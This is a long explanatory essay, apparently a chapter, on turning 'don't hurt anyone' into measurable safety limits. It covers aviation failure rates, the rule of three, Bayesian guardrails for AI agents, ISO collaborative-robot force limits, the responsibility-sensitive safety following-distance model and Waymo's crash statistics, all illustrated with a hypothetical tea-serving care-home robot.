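The figure of one in a billion goes back to the 1960s, when British officials were certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of one per 10 million hours for all catastrophic system failures combined. Checking every failure against a joint total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours.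 The figure therefore rests on an accident rate and two rough guesses, but the FAA has kept it because aircraft that meet it, along with the other rules, have been acceptably safe in service.

The other rules matter as much as the numerical limit. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a catastrophe requires two failures at once, and their combined probability is exactly one in a billion. The design is still unacceptable, because one of the failures can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours. The probability that it is present can reach 4 in 1,000, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000 for hidden failures. A tea robot whose tilt sensor could be dead for weeks unnoticed would have the same defect.

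### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish between 100 separate deaths and one accident that kills 100 people, so regulators also use curves that plot a number of deaths, N, against the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Dalrymple and colleagues call these societal risk curves and suggest that society could use one to set a clear level of safety for AI.

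British regulators have used one point on such a curve for industrial sites: 50 deaths no more than once in 5,000 years. The simplest curve through that point is a frequency of 0.01/N, which allows accidents with ten times as many deaths only a tenth as often. A regulator especially averse to large disasters would use a steeper curve.

Nuclear inspectors in Britain are stricter. A consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (ONR is the Office for Nuclear Regulation) gives two levels for each kind of risk:

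| Yearly risk from radiation accidents | Unacceptable above | Inspectors seek no further improvement below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a given person | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 100 or more deaths from one site | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The simple curve would allow an accident with 100 deaths once in 10,000 years, so the nuclear limit is ten times as strict. Between the two levels, inspectors expect the operator to keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

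The ONR draft also warns operators against justifying a dangerous period by averaging its risk over a longer one. Suppose a faulty gripper makes the tea robot scald someone in 1% of deliveries for one week, and the robot scalds no one in the other 51. The average risk for the year is about 0.0002 per delivery, well within the limit of 0.0005, even though three or four residents are scalded in the faulty week. A testable limit therefore has to state the event, the unit of exposure, the people it covers, the longest averaging period allowed and the level of confidence the evidence must provide.

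### The rule of three

Suppose the true probability of a scald is p per delivery and the deliveries are independent. The chance of n deliveries without a scald is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean record of n deliveries, we can reject, with 95% confidence, every value of p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value we can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

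For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a limit of 0.0005, the tea robot needs 6,000 deliveries without a scald, or 120 days of normal work. If one scald occurs during the test, it needs about 9,500 deliveries in total.

If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, the rule lets us conclude, at 95% confidence, only that its failure rate is below three in a million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is a little generous, because a car with exactly that rate would complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time.

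Deaths on the road are much rarer than interventions. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. For a limit of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours, the same calculation gives three billion hours without a catastrophe.

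No number of clean trials reduces 3/n to zero, and the count is valid only while the system and its surroundings stay the same. A software update arguably restarts the count. Dalrymple and colleagues add that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would make the earlier miles a poor guide to future risk. For rare and severe harms, engineers therefore need a model of how the harm happens, so that they can combine evidence about its separate causes.

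### When the model is wrong

Errors in the world model compound like the person detector's misses. If each step goes wrong with probability at most ε, the guarantee over n steps falls to (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error of one in a million over a million steps,

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

The formula assumes that the chance of an error stays below ε at every step, whatever has happened so far. If we know only that each step, taken by itself, has at most an ε chance of error, the guarantee falls to 1 − nε, which here is zero.

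If the tea robot's model takes ten steps a second, a ten-minute delivery has 6,000 steps. An error of one in a million per step gives a guarantee of 0.994, so the robot fails to meet the required 0.9995. To meet it, the error per step has to be below about 1 in 12 million. By the rule of three, showing this by direct testing takes 36 million steps without an error, or 6,000 deliveries. Testing the robot without any model takes the same number. The model saves work only if other evidence, such as the burn experiments or data from other robots, supports it, or if engineers can reuse it for many designs.

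### A cautious bound over rival theories

Engineers rarely know ε. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that one of many theories of the world is true, and examines how to bound the risk without knowing which one. It treats harm as a yes-or-no event, H = 1 or H = 0, whose probability depends on the theory, the situation and the proposed action. Before each action, a guardrail calculates a bound on this probability and blocks the action if the bound is above a limit.

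Each theory starts with a prior probability. After each observation, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted it well and lowers that of the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tea robot has three theories about a new resident:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of a scald if the robot hands her the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Steady hands | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
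| A tremor | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| She will grab at the cup | 0.01 | 0.2 |

The average over the theories is about 0.003, which is far too low if the third theory is true. Using the worst conceivable theory would block nearly every action, so Bengio and colleagues look for a plausible theory that predicts a high risk of harm.

Their first result covers independent observations from a fixed source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, then picks the theory with the largest product. In the table the products are 0.00009, 0.0009 and 0.002, so the guardrail picks the third theory and uses its predicted risk of 0.2. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough observations, the risk under the chosen theory is at least as high as the true risk. They assume that there are at most countably many theories, that no two theories make the same predictions,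 and that the true theory has a prior above zero. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

A robot's observations aren't independent, because what it sees depends on what it did before. For this case, the guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses the fact that the true theory's probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior.

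With α = 0.05, the robot drops the third theory and uses a bound of 0.01. But if the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and we want 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.005. The robot then keeps the third theory, and the bound is 0.2. In practice we don't know the true theory's prior, so we can't tell how small α has to be.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten hidden bits determine how much each arm pays on average, and the machine explodes if a single payment is too large, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 moves, a very small α prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every move, which also left the player with little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average,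 sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the cautious bound in practice, at least in a problem this small.

A limit on the risk of each action has to take account of how many actions there will be. One guardrail was given the true theory, which a real guardrail would not have, and allowed any move with a risk of up to 10%. Explosions were still common, because 25 moves with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

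The bound also doesn't define H. The developer needs a process that produces data about harm, though not a formula for it, and Bengio and colleagues leave that process to future work. They point out that "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" make identical predictions as long as the records are accurate, so data alone can't favour the right one. In June 2025, Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals and could serve as a guardrail for AI agents.

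### Who sets the number

British officials chose aviation's acceptable risk level largely by themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues would prefer collective deliberation. Ammann's programme funds research on procedures that let diverse groups deliberate over acceptable risks, and on mathematical methods for combining their preferences when information about those preferences is incomplete.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies which options a group should consent to when each member ranks the options and marks the acceptable ones. It gives three reasons to reject an option: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists. A simple vote addresses only the first. Suppose 50 residents consider ten versions of the tea robot's rules, and 35 of them accept a fast robot with very hot tea. The other 15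 have tremors and are afraid of it. Under one rule the paper proposes, a group of voters can block an option if they all find it unacceptable and all prefer more than a certain share of the options to it. That share is one minus the group's share of the voters, which is 70% here. The 15 residents can therefore block the fast robot if they all rank at least eight of the other versions above it.

Requiring everyone's agreement protects minorities more strongly, but there may be no option that everyone accepts. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) allow random mixtures of options and ask each person only whether a proposed mixture is acceptable. In their example, three people each reject at least one of three options, and no option satisfies all of them, but they all accept a mixture that uses the options 25%, 60% and 15% of the time. If no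 mixture is acceptable to everyone, their algorithm proves it, and the right response is to add a better option, such as a cup with a lid.

Choo and colleagues assume that people judge a mixture by its average value to them. Under this assumption, the third person in the example accepts a mixture that uses the first two options 85% of the time, even though they would reject both outright. The assumption may be reasonable for small inconveniences, but it is harder to believe when a resident considers one of the options dangerous.

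Legislators have written some numerical thresholds for AI harm into law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, which must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

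These laws quantify severity but not probability. SB 53 covers "foreseeable and material" risks and requires large developers to publish their own thresholds, whereas aircraft manufacturers have to meet limits set by others. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security (2025)* argues that AI has no socially accepted risk thresholds, and that this lets developers use the vocabulary of safety engineering while measuring themselves against thresholds nobody can verify.

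### Harms below the threshold

A threshold of 50 casualties in one incident excludes an incident with 49, and also a product that makes a million people slightly worse off. Harms that aren't measured in casualties or money, such as humiliation, never reach it. The tea robot's limit on scalds also leaves out other harms. A robot could stay within that limit for years while residents who used to walk to the kitchen lose the strength to do so.

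Defenders of thresholds can reply that a number for one harm doesn't legalise the others. SB 53 uses its definition to decide which risks developers must plan for and report, and someone who suffers a smaller injury can still sue. Regulators can also address risks they can't quantify. The FAA found that it couldn't determine probabilities for equipment such as emergency lighting, because evacuations differ too much, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests. A care home could do the same by requiring the robot to invite residents who can walk to fetch their own tea. This answers the objection only for harms that someone has already noticed, since a regulator has to know about a problem before requiring a feature to prevent it.

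## Two finished translations: robots that touch people, and cars

Engineers have fully translated "don't hurt anyone" into numbers for two kinds of machine. Industrial robots that work beside people without a fence must stay below set limits on force and pressure. For self-driving cars, one method turns a legal duty of care into a following distance, and another turns the speed change in a crash into a probability of injury.

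### From pain to newtons

In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) translated the factory norm "don't hurt the worker" into ISO/TS 15066, a specification for collaborative robots, which may touch workers in normal use. It uses the onset of pain as a proxy for harm. Pressure usually hurts before it damages tissue, so a robot that stays near the pain threshold should rarely injure anyone.

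The pressure limits come from a project of the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV). DGUV's *Pain threshold map* defines the pain threshold as the point at which a growing sense of pressure first becomes painful. According to DGUV, researchers at the University of Mainz measured it on 100 people, three times at each of 29 points on the body. They held the body part still on a bench, then used an algometer to press a small square plunger with rounded edges against the skin with a force that rose almost linearly.

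ISO/TS 15066 sets each pressure limit at the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds, so about three quarters of the volunteers had felt pain by the time the pressure reached the limit. The committee could have chosen the lowest threshold, but that would have made the robots slower. It had to decide how much discomfort was acceptable, because the measurements alone couldn't determine which percentile to use.

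The force limits, which matter for blunt contact, had a weaker basis. They came from a literature survey, and according to a later DGUV report, nobody had verified them in experiments on people. The German research institute Fraunhofer IFF has since tested more than 100 volunteers with a pendulum and an algometer to calculate new limits for all 29 body parts. Its researchers stopped a test when the volunteer reached the pain threshold or began to swell or bruise, according to the trade magazine Design World. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports a separate clinical trial of pain from impacts.

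KAN (2014), a German commission on occupational safety and standards, argued that standards should classify severity by the mechanical stress that causes pain rather than by the pain itself. But the study it was discussing had found no physical variable that would give useful limits for every kind of strain and every part of the body, so the limits come in a long table with separate entries for each body region.

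| ISO/TS 15066 value | Chest | Hands and fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest force when clamped | 140 N | 140 N |
| Highest force in a brief impact | 280 N | 280 N |
| Highest pressure when clamped | 120 N/cm² (breastbone) | 190 N/cm² (back of the weaker hand) |
| Stiffness | 25 N/mm | 75 N/mm |
| Effective mass | 40 kg | 0.6 kg |

Unlike someone who is only pushed, a clamped person can't move away. The limits for brief impacts are twice as high because people tolerate more force for a shorter time. DGUV cites earlier evidence for this and for an effect of the contact area's size and shape. Impacts to the head and neck were not allowed at all, according to a Fraunhofer IFF overview (2019).

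### The speed limit for an arm

An engineer can limit a robot arm's speed, but can't directly program how much force it exerts on somebody's chest in a collision. ISO/TS 15066 converts the 280-newton limit for the chest into a speed limit by treating the collision as two masses with a spring between them.

1. The effective mass of the robot is m_R = M/2 + m_L, where M is the mass of its moving parts and m_L is the load it carries.
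2. The two masses combine into μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R), where m_H is the effective mass of the body part. If one mass is much smaller than the other, μ is close to the smaller one.
3. The energy available to compress the body is ½μv², where v is the speed at which robot and person approach each other.
4. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F has stored an energy of F²/2k.
5. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

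v = F_max / √(μk).

Suppose the tea robot's arm has 12 kg of moving parts and carries a 1 kg tray, so m_R is 7 kg. For the chest, μ is 5.96 kg and k is 25,000 N/m, so the permitted speed is 280 / √(5.96 × 25,000) = 0.73 metres per second. For a free hand, μ is only 0.55 kg and the permitted speed is 1.38 metres per second. The force limit is the same for both, but the robot can move faster near a free hand because the hand is light and moves out of the way.

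The same formula works for pressure if F_max is set to the pressure limit times the contact area. If the edge of the tray touches the breastbone over only 0.2 cm², the impact limit of 240 N/cm² allows 48 newtons, and the arm has to slow down to 0.12 metres per second. Rounding the edge of the tray would cost much less than running the arm that slowly.

To check the finished robot, an engineer fixes a measuring instrument in its path and drives the arm into it. The instrument contains a force sensor behind a spring as stiff as the body part in question, and a pressure-sensitive film can record how the force is distributed. The peak force in the first half second has to stay below the impact limit, and any force after that has to stay below the clamping limit. Because the instrument is bolted down, it can't recoil as a person would, so it measures a higher force, which at least errs on the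 side of safety. In the chest example, it would register about 304 newtons at 0.73 metres per second, and the arm would fail a test that it should pass according to the formula.

The limits now have firmer legal and technical standing than in 2016. The Robot Report explains that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, added the requirements for collaborative use formerly in ISO/TS 15066. The limit values are in the second part, ISO 10218-2, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. The first part also specifies a test for the maximum force that some lighter-duty robots can exert, according to ANSI, the American standards institute.

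### People and contacts outside the limits

The tea robot can't use these numbers as they are. ISO (2025) excludes applications where the public or non-working adults have access, and the scope in ISO's *Robotics* (2025) also excludes healthcare. A care home has residents, visitors and toddlers, and the Mainz measurements don't cover a toddler's ribs or a 90-year-old's skin. A push of 280 newtons that a worker would tolerate easily could knock a frail resident over, and the fall would do far more damage than the push.

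The model also excludes blades and needles, because they cut or pierce instead of pressing, and the tests on volunteers used only a blunt plunger with rounded edges. The tests pressed each point only three times, so they can't show what happens to a worker whom the same arm bumps 50 times a shift. The limits cover only contact with the robot, so an arm could meet all of them and still spill hot tea in someone's lap.

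Humanoid robots make these gaps more pressing. Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025 (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). He alleges that Figure dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots could fracture a human skull. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), the complaint cites impact tests in which the F.02 model reportedly generated more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull. It also describes a malfunctioning robot that gashed a steel refrigerator door. Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed him for poor performance (Notebookcheck, *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*).

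A court may decide why Gruendel lost his job without deciding how dangerous the robot is. An independent laboratory could measure the force of a blow in an afternoon, but the standard for industrial arms doesn't specify what a humanoid has to achieve. Cutting the power makes an arm bolted to the floor safe, but it makes a robot on two legs fall over, possibly onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect. By 2025, an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Until such a standard is in force, a maker of humanoids can use the contact limits from ISO 10218 but has to work out the risk of falls for itself.

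### A following distance from the duty of care

A limit on force would be little use for a car, since any car fast enough to be useful can kill. A strict ban on collisions fails too. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, points out that a car surrounded by motorway traffic can do nothing to stop the others from hitting it. The paper's model, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others.

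The model formalises the duty of care, the tort law principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues break it down into five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

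The first rule becomes a formula. A rear car travels at speed v_r behind a front car at speed v_f. In the worst case the model considers, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as a_max. The rear car accelerates at a_acc throughout its response time ρ, then brakes at only a_min until it stops. The smallest safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max),

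or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

Two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when the front car brakes hard, at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes gently, at 4 m/s². It covers 10.4 metres before it starts to brake, reaching 21.5 metres per second, and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. At the cars' initial speed, that is a gap of 2.2 seconds, close to the two seconds that many driving instructors teach.

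The answer depends heavily on the assumed braking:

| Hardest braking of the front car | Gentlest braking of the rear car | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 35 m |
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 43 m |
| 10 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 48 m |
| Stops instantly | 4 m/s² | 68 m |
| 8 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 62 m |
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 24 m |

If the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car has to start braking at a_min or harder within ρ, and continue until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than a_max. The proof is by induction. Each dangerous period starts from a safe distance, the required braking prevents a collision, and the period ends with a safe distance or a standstill, so the same argument applies to the next one.

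*Slow Down, Move Over (2023)* repeats this work in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, and proves that the model prevents collisions in the direction of travel. The proof also applies to program code derived from the model. If a simulation of an unproved version ends in a collision, engineers can trace the failure to the model.

When several cars are nearby, the computer works out the permitted acceleration for each one separately and obeys the strictest limit. This is fast, but it works only if the requirements don't conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached too quickly from behind, it could have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the one in front. The basic rule therefore makes the car behind solely responsible for keeping a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose this rule partly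 because it is easy to verify.

### Blame is not injury

The formula uses speeds and distances but doesn't measure injury. Suppose the rear car is 43 metres behind and assumes the front car will brake at no more than 8 m/s², but the front car brakes at 10. If the rear car does only the minimum that the rule requires, it needs 5 more metres to stop than it has, and it hits the front car at about 6.3 metres per second. It isn't to blame, because it complied with the rule, but the people in both cars have still been in a crash. A car that has kept too short a distance is at fault whether the collision scratches a bumper or kills a family. A car that puts avoiding fault first may even choose the faster of two collisions, as in the experiment with rulebooks.

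Supporters of the model can reply that no manufacturer can guarantee more, because injury depends on what everyone on the road does and a manufacturer can prove only what its own car does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that there would be no accidents if every road user followed the rules and the assumptions about braking held. Avoiding blame would then also prevent injury, but roads with human drivers are a long way from that.

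A second criticism concerns when danger begins, because assigning blame requires knowing when the distance became unsafe and who failed to respond. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark (2018)* adds realistic delays to the model and finds that this moment can differ between the two cars. It also isn't obvious that every accident has such a moment. The paper still states a theorem that a car which follows the policy won't be responsible for an accident, but the definitions need more care than the simple version suggests.

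*Algorithmic Ethics (2021)* objects that the original model gives equations for the cars' motion but no logic for the rules, so nobody can derive what the rules jointly imply. The paper supplies a logic of obligation and permission, in which a car is obliged to avoid aggressive driving and permitted to drive assertively. The line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on the society, since a merge that is normal in Rome might count as aggressive in Oslo.

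Choosing the parameters raises the same issue. A high a_max covers more emergencies but leads to such long gaps that other drivers will keep cutting in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that regulators should set the values, because these define what drivers may assume about one another. Researchers have also tried to calibrate the values on records of ordinary driving and have extended the model to swerving and uncertain perception. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (2022)* cites this work.

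Perception is probably the weakest point, because the proof assumes that the car accurately measures the distance to the car ahead. To reach their target of one death per billion hours, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundant sensing systems, and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate them. This estimate holds if two systems fail independently. Each then needs a failure rate of about 1 in 32,000 hours, which, by the rule of three, some 95,000 hours without a failure would show. But a low sun can blind one camera and also disrupt the system that checks it, much as a blanket hides a resident from both of the tea robot's sensors.

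### From a speed change to an injury

The other translation starts from the crash. Its main quantity is delta-V, the total change in a vehicle's velocity during a collision. If two cars stay together after they hit, conservation of momentum gives the delta-V of the first as

ΔV₁ = v · m₂ / (m₁ + m₂),

where v is the speed at which they approached each other. Two equal cars that meet at 40 miles per hour each undergo a change of 20.

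Doctors and crash investigators grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) through 3 (serious) to 6 (untreatable). A person's worst single injury determines their overall grade. Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, fitted curves to American crash records from 2010 to 2015. For frontal crashes, the probability that an occupant suffers a serious or worse injury, or dies, is

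p = 1 / (1 + exp(6.9774 − 0.1620 D)),

where D is the delta-V in miles per hour. The corresponding constants for rear-end crashes are 8.0329 and 0.1793. They give:

| Delta-V | Frontal crash | Rear-end crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 20 mph | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 30 mph | 10.7% | 6.6% |
| 40 mph | 37.8% | 29.7% |

In the crash between two RSS cars at 6.3 metres per second (14 mph), each car's velocity changes by about 7 mph, and the rear-end curve gives a roughly 0.1% probability of serious injury. The risk also depends on the vehicles' masses. If a car collides head-on with one twice as heavy at a closing speed of 40 mph, its velocity changes by 26.7 mph and the heavier car's by 13.3 mph. The frontal curve gives risks of 6.6% and 0.8%, so people in the lighter car are about eight times as likely to be seriously hurt.

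The curves are unreliable at very low and very high delta-V. At a delta-V of zero, the frontal curve for injuries of any grade gives a probability of 18%, which makes no sense physically. Wang's data come only from crashes in which at least one vehicle needed a tow, and he warns that these crashes are more severe than crashes in general. Above about 60 mph, the curve for moderate or worse injuries lies above the curve for all injuries, which is impossible. Wang had to reset the resulting negative probabilities to zero.

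Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses more detailed models. *An omni-directional model of injury risk in planar crashes* (McMurry, Cormier and colleagues) estimates the risk for impacts from any direction and accounts for the occupant and the vehicle. Its data cover adults in fairly new cars and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. *A mechanistic approach to modeling omnidirectional motorcyclist injury risk* (Schubert, Campolettano and colleagues) provides a separate model for motorcyclists. There is less evidence on injury risk for people outside vehicles because, as Waymo (2024) notes, many of these collisions are never reported to the police or an insurer.

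An engineer can use such a model to grade the severity of a simulated collision. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data (2020)* sorts real and simulated collisions into four classes, from S0, where no injury is expected, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. A collision is rated S1 or higher if the chance of a minor or worse injury is at least 10%.

### The attentive driver as a baseline

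A probability of injury still needs a standard of comparison. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System (2022)* uses a model of a sober human driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Engineers put the software and the model driver into the same simulated emergencies and compare how often each collides and how often each causes an injury. They can make the test stricter by giving the model driver faster reactions, which amounts to comparing the software with a more skilled part of the population.

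Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue against relying on simulators. Engineers may have checked that a simulator predicts the accident rate of one version of the software to within a billionth. But a new version might, once in 100 million cases, do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the earlier check doesn't ensure that the simulated drivers would be confused too. Waymo's record on real roads is a partial answer, although it can only confirm a decision after the cars are on the road.

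Whether a car counts as having harmed someone can depend on the baseline, as a case from January 2026 shows. A child stepped into the road from behind a tall SUV during the morning drop-off at a school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. Waymo's model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, as KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports. If that prediction is right and the human driver is the baseline, the comparative account implies that the car benefited the child.

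The comparison assumes the car was already going 17 mph, however. Equally hard braking over the same distance always reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, here 17² − 6² = 253. The square root of 253 is 15.9, so with the same braking, a car arriving at just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. Both speeds are approximate, but the calculation shows that the car's speed on approach may have mattered as much as its reaction. A human driver who saw a tall SUV outside a school might have slowed down beforehand. The fourth rule of RSS, about limited visibility, requires this kind of care, but a test that starts when the emergency starts can't check for it.

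### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Fewer crashes than human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Any injury | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
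| Injury to a cyclist | 86% |

The first figure is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 extends to about 9, which would still be a reduction of roughly 85%. Deaths alone are too rare to compare, since human drivers at the average American rate would cause about three in that distance.

The methods come from peer-reviewed papers. The latest on crash types, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and finds the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newer figures show the same pattern. Waymo had 15 intersection crashes with injuries, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 predicted.

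The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, published an independent check in July 2026. Its researchers read the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than people have. The result varied between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the data covered few miles. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

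Some assumptions behind these figures favour Waymo. It raises the human injury rate because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Driverless cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) finds that 52% of driverless cars in crashes, across all operators, had no passenger. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, or 44% of those where the driverless car carried a passenger, compared with 66% of comparable human crashes. Jang concludes that occupancy explains about 42% of the gap. A passenger judging how safe the ride is should discount the injury figures accordingly, though Jang's result doesn't affect how often the cars crash.

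The cars also drive only on mapped city streets, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out, and Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is the right comparison for the effect of robotaxis on a city's roads, but not for someone choosing between a robotaxi and driving home sober.

Jang's findings also show how the two translations differ. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front only about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Under RSS, the driverless car would be blameless in most of these crashes, so a regulator who counted only blame would find little wrong. But rear-end crashes account for about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. If abrupt braking provoked some of them, a regulator could detect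 that by measuring injuries, but probably not by measuring blame. Jang looked for signs of this and found none in the rear-end data.

### Where traffic rules fit

Traffic law is already halfway to a specification. Legislators wrote most of it in terms of speeds, lines, lights and distances, which cars can measure. German law, for example, requires drivers to keep far enough behind a vehicle that they can normally stop even if it brakes suddenly. With d from the RSS formula, this could become

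G( follows(a, b) ⇒ gap(a, b) ≥ d ),

where a and b are cars. The word "normally" still needs translating. If another driver cuts in, the gap becomes too short through no fault of the car behind, so an exception has to give it some seconds to restore the distance. German law also forbids the driver in front to brake hard without a compelling reason. A computer can detect hard braking, but "compelling reason" needs its own definition, and judges have spent decades working out whether a squirrel counts.

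Some regulators have put the numbers into the rule. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a gap of at least 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or about 27 metres. That is shorter than the 33 metres the RSS formula gives at that speed with the values used above. Every manufacturer that sells such a system under the regulation can test for the required gap.

Obeying traffic law can conflict with avoiding harm. A car may have to cross a solid line to leave room for a cyclist, and rulebooks exist partly to set which rule takes priority in such cases. The law helps both translations by making other people predictable. The assumption that an oncoming car will stay on its side of the road is reasonable only because a rule requires it and nearly everyone complies.

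### Why engineers could finish these two

A robot arm injures people mainly by hitting or squeezing them, and a car mainly by colliding with something. In each case, engineers can largely predict the injury from a few measurable quantities, such as force, pressure and delta-V. If they limit those quantities, they don't have to foresee every way someone could be injured.

Researchers had also measured what bodies can tolerate. They could ask volunteers about pain, but they can't ethically test injuries such as broken necks on people, so the injury curves depend on decades of crash investigations that governments funded for other reasons. The models are weaker where such records are scarce, as they are for cyclists and pedestrians.

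Both settings are also restricted. The robot limits apply to adults at work, whom an employer can train and keep away from the machine. Waymo chooses which streets its cars use and can withdraw the cars from a city.

Finally, an ISO committee had the authority to choose the numbers that physics left open. It chose the 75th percentile, and a factory that stays below the limits doesn't have to agree with each worker on how much pain is acceptable. Less has been settled for cars. The UN has fixed some distances, but Waymo decides for itself when its software is ready for American roads, and says its crash statistics aren't meant to establish what is safe enough. The manager of the tea robot's care home can use the physics of both bumps and burns, but can't rely on the committee's decision about acceptable pain, because the home falls outside the scope of ISO 10218-2.

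## Checking that the specification says what was meant

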